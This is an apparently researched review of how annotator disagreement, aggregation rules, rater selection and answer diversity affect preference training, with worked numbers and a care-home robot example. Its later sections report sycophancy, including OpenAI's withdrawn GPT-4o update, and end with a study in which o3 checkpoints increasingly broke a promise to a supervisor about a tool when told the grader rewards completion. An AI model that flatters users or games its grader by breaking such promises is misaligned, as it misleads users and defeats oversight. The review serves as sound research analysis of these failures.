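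The review is a useful summary of the criticisms, but it does not measure how often majority labels cause harm. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which tend to find papers already critical of standard practice. Munir and colleagues also report that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. The results from DICES only partly support this. Oesterling and colleagues found that the rules fitted to the majority's labels were closest to those of women, white people, college graduates and the youngest raters, who were the largest groups in the pool. A majority vote favours the largest groups of annotators, and in some pools those will include men.

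Munir and colleagues also criticise kappa and alpha because a developer can raise them by dropping annotators who dissent. This is a danger, but a developer can also raise them by fixing unclear instructions, which may harm nobody.

There are good reasons to want a single label. The robot must either take the tray or leave it. A resident's family can read and challenge a written rule such as "treat a first no as a no", and an auditor can check whether the robot follows it. Some labels are also plainly wrong, and a developer who keeps every disagreement keeps those mistakes too. Even some deep disagreement may come from missing knowledge. Munir and colleagues report that annotators can disagree on as much as 71% of possible hate speech from conflict zones, and that discussion among local experts can resolve this. In such cases, some annotators probably lacked context that others had.

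The share of disagreement that is error will vary from task to task. Zhang and colleagues analyzed two preference datasets and attributed fewer than 25% of the disagreements to pure error (cited in Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025, *Position*). If that is right, deleting all disagreement from those datasets would remove at least three legitimate differences for every mistake.

Xu and colleagues cite courts as an example of how to make one decision while preserving several views. Judges who disagree issue a single binding ruling by majority vote, but the court publishes the dissents, and later judges can draw on them. A developer could likewise train the robot on one rule for trays and keep every annotator's label and reasons. If residents later complain that the robot gives up too easily, the developer can look up which annotators predicted this and why.

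### Checking a machine's suggestions

Many annotators now check a model's suggested labels instead of writing their own. This is faster and cheaper, but Munir and colleagues warn of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. If a model has already marked "Oh, don't trouble yourself" as a refusal, a checker may accept the label without considering whether the speaker meant to refuse.

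*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how 2,784 Americans check suggestions that they believe come from an AI. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures by hand to control the errors. They measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

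Average accuracy was about 67%, only modestly better than the 57% someone would have scored by rejecting every suggestion without reading it. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions, as one would expect if people avoid extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this small difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

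Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants noticeably better at catching later errors. Their attitudes towards AI mattered more. Those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate than sceptics, though only 1,230 of the participants answered the attitude questions.

No group in the experiment worked without suggestions, so the results cannot show how many errors came from anchoring and how many from the difficulty of the task. They do show that human checking is a weak safeguard when the checkers don't know the subject well. Agreement scores can hide this weakness, because five people who accept the same wrong suggestion agree perfectly. Beck and colleagues note that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated the quality of checked labels.

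### Pay, time and training

Annotators can also produce poor labels because their employers give them too little time or training. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, published it with the advocacy group TechEquity. The union campaigns for better conditions and recruited participants through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may well be overrepresented. The German development agency GIZ (2026) shares the union's concern and describes data work worldwide as systematically undervalued.

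The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour. About 69% of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of them said the targets were often too short to do the work accurately. One worker described having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for only five.

According to the report's summary, 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, but the detailed figures are less dramatic. Nearly half received such tasks every week: 20% several times a day and 26% several times a week. Another 37% said "sometimes", meaning at least once a month.

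Fear of losing work may also affect labels. Among respondents, 31% had been suspended, usually without pay, and most found the requirements for staying in good standing unclear. Munir and colleagues describe workers elsewhere who guess which answer the client wants because they fear not being paid. Such guesses would raise agreement scores while hiding what the annotators think.

The survey asked workers about their conditions but did not test their labels, so it cannot show how many errors each condition causes. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, though a larger or more attainable one might have. Participants did worst on errors that required knowledge of the rules, which suggests that training would help more than a small bonus.

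Employers can also let annotators skip tasks they don't understand. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage the contractors who rate its Gemini chatbot to skip specialised answers they didn't understand. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand instead. If Google doesn't record which parts a rater skipped, it can't give partial ratings less weight in training.

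## Training experiments: changing who rates and how ratings are combined

Studies of annotators show how labels differ, but not how much those differences change a trained model. To find out, researchers train models on different versions of the same data and compare the models' outputs.

### Five ways of merging the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Many of the prompts were hostile, such as one asking why women are such a nuisance. An open model without safety training wrote the answers. To vary them, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

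Each participant rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, of which 5,475 were for toxicity. The toxicity ratings covered 1,761 answers, so each answer had about three raters.

Ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, but this includes small differences, such as between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people who broadly share a view will often differ by one step, and three people rating at random would all give the same rating only 4% of the time.

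The differences between groups were modest. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so if 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would. Toxicity ratings did not differ detectably by political views or ethnicity, but conservatives rated answers higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher than white participants did.

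The team then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. To compare ways of handling disagreement, the researchers repeated the training with five versions of the data. The table shows what each version does with an answer that three people rated 1, 2 and 5, and how far the models' toxicity score fell after training.

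| Version of the data | Treatment of ratings 1, 2 and 5 | Number of labels | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating | Keeps all three | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average | Rounds the mean, 2.67, to 3 | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | Picks one at random, because they tie | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater | Keeps one person's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Full agreement | Drops the answer | About 260 | 0.039 |

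Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. It also left three times as many labels, but dataset size probably explains little of the difference. Averaging leaves one label per answer, just as majority voting does, yet it achieved 95% of the reduction from keeping every rating, and 45% more than voting. Dataset size is a better explanation for the poor result of full agreement, which left only about 260 answers. Some doubt remains because the label counts in the table are derived from the study's design, and Ali and colleagues do not report how many training pairs each version produced.

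A more likely explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and a five-point scale. The three ratings often all differ, and when there are only two raters, any disagreement is a tie. The researchers broke ties at random, so in these cases the "majority" was one person's rating. This would explain why voting did barely better than using a single rater. Averaging uses all three ratings and cancels out some of their noise.

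Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging did well in their experiment, which weakens this conclusion because averaging also erases disagreement. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as 2, 2 and 3. The experiment is good evidence that developers lose useful information when they throw ratings away, but much weaker evidence that the models learned anything about minority views.

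Coarser scales also lost information. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale. The researchers made the coarser versions by converting the same ratings, and the yes-or-no version had less data because it left out neutral ratings.

The team also trained models on the ratings of separate groups, using an equal number of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

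The results for emotional awareness are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white participants had, so the two groups may apply different standards. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could therefore get lower scores from GPT-4o-mini even if it did well by their standard. Two human experts checked 50 of the scored answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, but two experts can't represent all the groups. A better test would have new people from each group rate both models' answers.

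All seven models were "uncensored" versions, which leave plenty of toxicity to remove. The same ratings might change an ordinary commercial chatbot much less.

### Choosing raters by lottery

Few public preference datasets record who the raters were. The best-known exception is PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. Its participants talked with various chatbots, scored the competing answers at each turn, and gave details such as their age, religion and education.

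In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to test sortition, the random selection of a panel that matches the population, as in a citizens' assembly. From 1,394 raters, they drew a panel of 145 to match American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A group that makes up 20% of the population, for example, had to fill between 18% and 22% of the places. The pool allowed no larger panel under these rules.

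An ordinary random draw would rarely meet all the quotas, so a program searches for panels that do and assigns each a probability of being drawn. It sets these probabilities to maximize the chance of selection for the rater least likely to be picked, then for the next least likely, and so on. This gives each rater i a selection probability πᵢ.

"Hard panel" training uses only the comparisons made by the k people drawn. It adjusts the model to minimise

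L(hard) = (1/k) × Σ Lᵢ, summed over the panel

where Lᵢ is the average DPO loss over rater i's comparisons. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's actual choice, or 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. Averaging within each rater first ensures that someone who made a hundred comparisons counts no more than someone who made ten.

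The weighted version, called the "soft panel", uses everybody's comparisons and minimises

L(soft) = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ, summed over the whole pool

Suppose a pool has eight younger raters and two older ones, and a panel of four must include two of each. Each younger rater then has a 0.25 probability of being picked, and each older rater is certain to be picked. If the model's average loss is 0.3 for the younger raters and 0.7 for the older ones, the plain average over the pool is 0.38. Weighting each rater's loss by that probability gives a loss of (8 × 0.25 × 0.3 + 2 × 1 × 0.7)/4, or 0.5, because each age group now has half the influence. A panel with two of each would also average 0.5. Sana and colleagues prove the general result that the weighted loss equals the hard panel's loss averaged over all possible draws.

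In theory, both versions have the same target, but the weighted version uses more data and does not depend on which random sample is drawn, so it should do at least as well.

The team trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them against a list of 75 principles, which about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle. It then ranked the models' answers to every question five times, seeing them in a new random order each time. These are the results for the largest model:

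| Comparison | Share of rankings won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard panel against full pool | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Weighted version against full pool | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's own US sample of 230 | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

If better representation caused the hard panel's lead, the weighted version should have had most of the same lead, but it gained only two points over an even split.

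The amount of data could also explain the ranking. The hard panel supplied 5,737 training pairs, PRISM's US sample 9,541 and the full pool 57,750. Models with less data ranked higher, with the hard-panel model first, the US-sample model second and the two full-pool models behind them. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard-panel model trained on each pair about 20 times and the full-pool models trained on each pair twice. Heavy repetition changes a model regardless of who the raters were.

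Training had changed the small-data models more, so Sana and colleagues retrained them for fewer steps to make the overall change in parameters about the same. The models still ranked in the same order, and the gaps between them shrank only a little. This makes the amount of change an unlikely explanation, but the retrained hard-panel model still saw each pair about 12 times. The experiment also used only one panel, and the intervals in the table do not include the variation from which raters happened to be picked. One control would be to train models on several groups of 145 raters picked without quotas. If these models did as well, the quotas would not be the cause.

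The way the researchers applied the weights may also have put the weighted version at a disadvantage. They trained on small batches of pairs and divided by the total weight in each batch, which weakens the effect of the weights. In a batch of one pair, the weight would cancel out completely. The two-point gain could come from either the quota weights or the rule that each rater counts equally, because the full-pool model had neither.

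The panel matched US proportions on religion, age and other quota traits, but only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US sample. Another 27 came from the UK, and most of the others came from elsewhere. Sana and colleagues call this a practical compromise to enlarge the pool. Yet the hard-panel model beat the one trained on PRISM's 230 US raters in a test of principles written by Americans. Either the quota traits matter more than country, or something other than representation explains the lead.

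GPT-5.2 ranked the answers, and no person judged them. Its repeated rankings agreed well with each other, but this shows only that it was consistent, and Americans might have ranked the same answers differently.

### When all the answers are alike

Raters can only choose from the answers they are shown. Suppose the resident says she will fetch the cup herself, and all four candidate replies offer to fetch it for her in slightly different words. A rater who values independence can't express that by choosing among them. The rater may pick the shortest or the most polite reply, and training will treat that choice as the rater's preference. A more varied panel of raters would have the same problem.

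Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, investigated how common this is. The team, mostly at Meta, released a first version in July 2025. They had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as asking for a wedding toast or for help talking to their mother, and chose between four answers to each.

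For most requests, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. Of the four answers to each of these requests, two leaned toward opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

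The researchers scored each choice as 0 for traditional or survival, 0.5 for balanced and 1 for secular-rational or self-expression, and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. They then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. Nearly all the models scored high on both dimensions. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

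The other 59% do not necessarily dislike what chatbots write, because the scores leave out every time someone chose Llama's ordinary answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time. People in other countries chose it less often, down to 35% in India.

Leaving out these choices also makes people's scores noisy. Each participant saw about seven requests on each of the two dimensions, and a typical American would have about three usable choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random three times would have a 30% chance of an average below 0.2 or above 0.8. Some of the apparent variety among people is therefore luck, whereas each model's score is an average over all the requests. The 41% is best read as a rough sign of a mismatch.

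People's values varied within each of the five countries but differed little between them. Zhang's team suspects this is because the requests were about everyday matters. Inglehart and Welzel found differences between countries by asking about God, abortion and national pride. For everyday requests, recruiting people in more countries may therefore add less variety than developers hope.

The models' leanings varied by language. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-minded answers. All 21 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may lean differently.

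A second finding does not depend on people's scores. Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times independently. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and one with survival values 30% of the time. If all requests were alike, the 15% would mean that each answer had about a 4% chance of being traditional, and a developer would need 23 answers to have a 60% chance of getting at least one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably help.

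The answers did become more varied when the team had a model write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%, although the instruction names neither. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

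They also tested whether this changes what a model can learn. GPT-4o played a rater with one fixed value, who always chose, for example, the most traditional answer to a prompt from PRISM. They then trained Llama models on these choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO expressed the value better than the original model did. A result of 50% means the model learned nothing.

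| Value the simulated rater preferred | Answers from one model, sampled independently | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Answers from one model, deliberately varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped a little with traditional and survival values, but asking a single model for variety worked far better for all four types of values.

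The same model labelled the data and graded the result. This would normally be a serious weakness, but it matters less here because the experiment tests whether training can pick up a rater's taste, whatever that taste is. The simulated rater also applied a single taste with unusual consistency. If the model learns barely anything from such a rater's judgments of near-identical answers, it will learn even less from those of a mixed group of real people. Zhang and colleagues admit that their positive result is less secure, since they measured the benefit of varied answers only for these two dimensions.

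The team used the method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. PRISM has only one rater per prompt, so researchers cannot use it to check whether two people would choose differently between the same answers. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

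Recruiting these people was difficult even at $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, only 4% of the annotators were 55 or over, and 69% were men. Everyone needed some English because the instructions were in English. Zhang's team could balance a subset of 2,215 people by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. A developer who wants ratings from care-home residents would probably spend much of the budget helping them take part.

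### Raters, aggregation or answers?

The effects are hard to compare across the three experiments because each team measured something different. Within the experiment by Ali and colleagues, however, several changes were on the same toxicity scale:

| Change | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of majority vote | 0.084 |

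The identity of the raters mattered least here, but men and women had given similar ratings. If women call an answer toxic 40% of the time and men 35%, as reported earlier, an evenly balanced pool would do so about 38% of the time, and a pool that is 89% male, like OpenAssistant's, about 36%. The mix of raters would matter more if the groups disagreed more.

The training method can matter more than any of these. When training targeted toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, reduced it by only 0.020. A developer who recruits a better panel and changes the training method at the same time could easily attribute an improvement to the wrong change.

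The largest effect in the three experiments came from changing the candidate answers. With DPO, deliberately varied answers raised the success rate for traditional values from 49% to 81%, while the lottery's hard panel won 62% of rankings against the full pool. This comparison favors the varied answers, because the simulated rater held a single extreme preference, which no real panel does. But the choice of answers also logically comes first, because if no candidate reply lets the resident fetch her own cup, neither a better panel nor a better voting rule can select one that does.

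The answers in PRISM may help explain why the lottery's weights had so little effect. Sana and colleagues changed how much influence different raters had, but those raters had chosen between answers that Zhang and colleagues found too similar to teach a model much about values. For example, people who disagree about religion may still agree on which of four secular answers is best.

However, varied answers help only if someone in the pool prefers the neglected answer and the aggregation rule lets that preference affect the result. Adding answers can also change the Borda winner. None of the three teams varied the answers and the raters in the same experiment. Four models would be enough for a first test, one for each combination of raters (a narrow pool or a representative panel) and answers (similar or varied).

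### Training that keeps disagreement

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on every comparison. Suppose seven raters prefer reply A and three prefer reply B. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of A, so training pushes the probability it gives to A towards 100%. With all ten comparisons, the average loss is −0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to A winning. This loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model learns that the choice is contested. Xu and colleagues cite research in which models trained on merged labels received as much reward for a decisive answer when raters were split as when they agreed.

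Graded ratings also contain some information about how strongly people feel, but developers often discard it. When Sana and colleagues turned PRISM's scores into pairs, they counted any gap as a preference, so a rater who found two answers almost equal had the same effect as one who found the second much worse. They did this to keep as much data as possible, and suggest requiring a minimum gap in future work. Developers could also train the model to prefer the higher-rated answer by a wider margin when the gap is larger. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting ratings and written evaluations alongside comparisons, partly because comparisons tend to favour assertive answers.

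A model that represents divided opinion does not necessarily represent who holds which view, so some methods model the raters separately. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues modelled individual annotators, which helped to recover minority views that majority voting had lost. Another method, MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), optimises for the worst-served group instead of the average.

Suppose 80% of users rate reply A at 0.9 and reply B at 0.7, while the other 20% rate A at 0.2 and B at 0.6. Averaging selects A, which scores 0.76 against 0.68 for B. MaxMin selects B, because the lowest group rating is 0.6 for B and 0.2 for A. Xu and colleagues propose measuring "minority regret", which is how much a minority loses compared with having a model made for it. In this example it would be 0.4 under averaging and zero under MaxMin.

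Under MaxMin, each member of the majority loses 0.2, and a very small group could decide the outcome for everyone. Estimates for a small group are also unreliable, so a few careless ratings could change which reply wins. The method is most attractive when the minority would otherwise lose a lot, as when a robot frightens some residents but mildly pleases the rest.

Developers could also avoid choosing a single reply for everyone. Ali and colleagues describe two proposals by Sorensen and colleagues (2024): models that users can steer towards a particular perspective, and models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. Steering suits a care home because a resident can tell the robot once that she prefers to fetch things herself. Matching the population would be a poor rule for physical help. If 60% of people want independence, the robot would let the same resident fetch things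 herself on six days out of ten and stop her on the other four, which would satisfy nobody.

### Quotas as a stand-in for values

A common objection to representative panels is that age, gender and ethnicity are poor proxies for what people value, and the experiments provide some support for it. Within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was only 0.33 to 0.44, so people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning often disagreed. The survey of five countries found much variation within each country and little between countries. Sap and colleagues found that ratings of prejudiced posts depended much more on raters' beliefs than on their race.

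Sana and colleagues concede that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". Their quotas also apply to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of widowed people and the right number of Black people but nobody who is both. And everyone on the panel chose to rate chatbots online, so quotas may leave some sampling bias, as weighting may have done in the Census Bureau's vaccine survey.

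A quota can work even if the chosen trait is an inaccurate proxy for individuals, because sampling bias shifts averages and the quota corrects the part of that shift associated with the trait. Women's and men's ratings produced measurably different models, despite the disagreement within each group. However, an effect of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 suggests that some quotas will achieve little.

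A representative panel can also be defended on grounds of legitimacy, even if it barely changes the trained model. Citizens' assemblies include people from every part of society because those affected by a decision have a claim to take part in it, whether or not they would have decided differently. But this argument depends on the panel representing the people affected. For a care-home robot, those would mainly be residents, and a panel that matched the American adult population would include hardly any of them.

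Developers could also set quotas for values directly, since the lottery works with any trait that the dataset records. Zhang's team asked annotators about their political orientation but did not balance the sample on it. Quotas on seven traits had already limited the panel to 145 people out of 1,394, so each new trait would require a smaller panel, looser quotas or a larger pool.

Xu and colleagues recommend quotas and careful records of who the annotators are, so that developers can correct imbalances later. They cite an analysis that found developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. With such records, a developer can check which traits predict disagreement on a particular task and set quotas for those traits. In the example of the resident and her cup, the most useful trait might be whether a rater needs help to walk, and none of the three teams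 set a quota for that.

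## When raters reward agreeable answers: evidence on truthfulness

Quotas can correct only for preferences that differ between groups, so even a perfectly representative panel will have any weakness that people of every age and background share.

Suppose a resident tells the care-home robot that she has taken her heart tablets, but the dispenser's log shows they are still inside. In one candidate reply the robot congratulates her, and in the other it points out the mistake. If raters tend to choose the congratulations, training will push the robot towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when it should correct them.

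### Shared faults and random slips

Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate when their errors are random, as in the earlier example of the plain insult, but less accurate when they all slightly prefer the kinder reply. The table shows how often the majority would choose the congratulations in each case.

| Number of raters | Each slips 30% of the time | Each prefers the congratulations 55% of the time |
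|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 55% |
| 5 | 16% | 59% |
| 101 | Almost never | 84% |

Agreement scores don't reveal a bias that raters share. If this bias led each rater to choose the congratulatory answer 90% of the time, two raters would agree on 82% of such items, and the labels would look excellent.

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote does not remove the fault either. A reward model that learns the 55% preference exactly will score the congratulations 0.20 higher than the correction, since log(55/45) = 0.20. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the congratulations by about 7.4. A robot that gave the wrong reply 20% of the time before training would give it 65% of the time afterwards.

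Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general result that training makes false agreement more common on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(score/λ) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the corrections. The final error rate also depends on the error rate before training. With the same ratings, a robot that was wrong 1% of the time before training would be wrong 7% of the time afterward.

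They also measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Because corrections scored higher on most questions, a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the questions on which agreement scored higher.

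### What raters choose

Much of the debate goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer.

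They then showed crowdworkers a user's misconception with two replies, one that endorsed it persuasively and one that corrected it and explained why. Five people judged each pair without internet access. The raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise, and majority voting did not solve this. They did not necessarily hold the misconception, so some of their errors probably came from ignorance, which raters can share, rather than from a liking for flattery.

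Agreement is often the right response, but earlier counts tended not to account for this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers from competing models. Community Alignment is the five-country dataset described earlier.

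| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of that preference was justified because many of the users' claims were true. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer still had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it had a disadvantage of 2.3 points.

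Raters therefore don't prefer flattery in every dataset. Their preference may depend on who they are, what they are asked to do and which answers they see. A language model judged how agreeable the answers were, though two other models gave results in the same overall direction. One of the researchers, Smitha Milli, also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a paragraph about the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were invented, so these rates were not measured in real conversations. But a care-home robot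 would probably store a similar profile of each resident, and cleaner ratings might not remove the profile's effect.

Some sycophancy also exists before any rater is involved. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. When a prompt included a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, every version shifted towards it, including those that had only been pretrained. A professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable person's.

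Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training abandoned them more often. Some of those versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so preference ratings can't be the whole cause, although the example answers used for fine-tuning may have included some written by chatbots that had learned from ratings.

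### Confident and long answers

Raters can also reward a false answer because it sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive answers.

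Other crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This does not prove that tone raised the ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. The missed errors are better evidence, because the researchers had a separate estimate of the number of errors.

Length is equally hard to separate from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares people's preferences with the scores they gave using a written checklist. Preferences identified the better answer more often than chance, and about 66% of that advantage was associated with length, but the better answers in that dataset also tended to be longer. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that visitors may favour long, confident answers with emojis. It attributes many such effects to ordinary human judgement rather than annotation errors.

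*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids the problem by using mathematics questions, where the length of an answer does not affect whether it is correct. A reward model may give detailed answers higher scores, but it should not score a long wrong answer above a short right one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

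The update reached all users by 25 April. The chatbot flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

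The update had done well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests before release, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users.

The user trial was a poor check on the new signal because the two measured much the same thing. If people click thumbs-up on flattering answers, they will probably also like a model trained on those clicks. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, because a person who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that confirms it.

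The case shows that a model can please users in a short trial and still behave in ways its developer considers unacceptable. It remains unproven that the thumbs signal was the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that each "may have played a part". The obvious test would be to compare the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal, but OpenAI's two accounts include no such comparison.

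### When a model follows its grader

A model might also learn to do whatever it expects to score well, even where the scores contain no human bias. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and articles. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

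Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Breaking the promise allowed it to complete the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The team found a similar trend, averaged over 14 tests, with harmless coding style choices such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the gap changed comparatively little during the run, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

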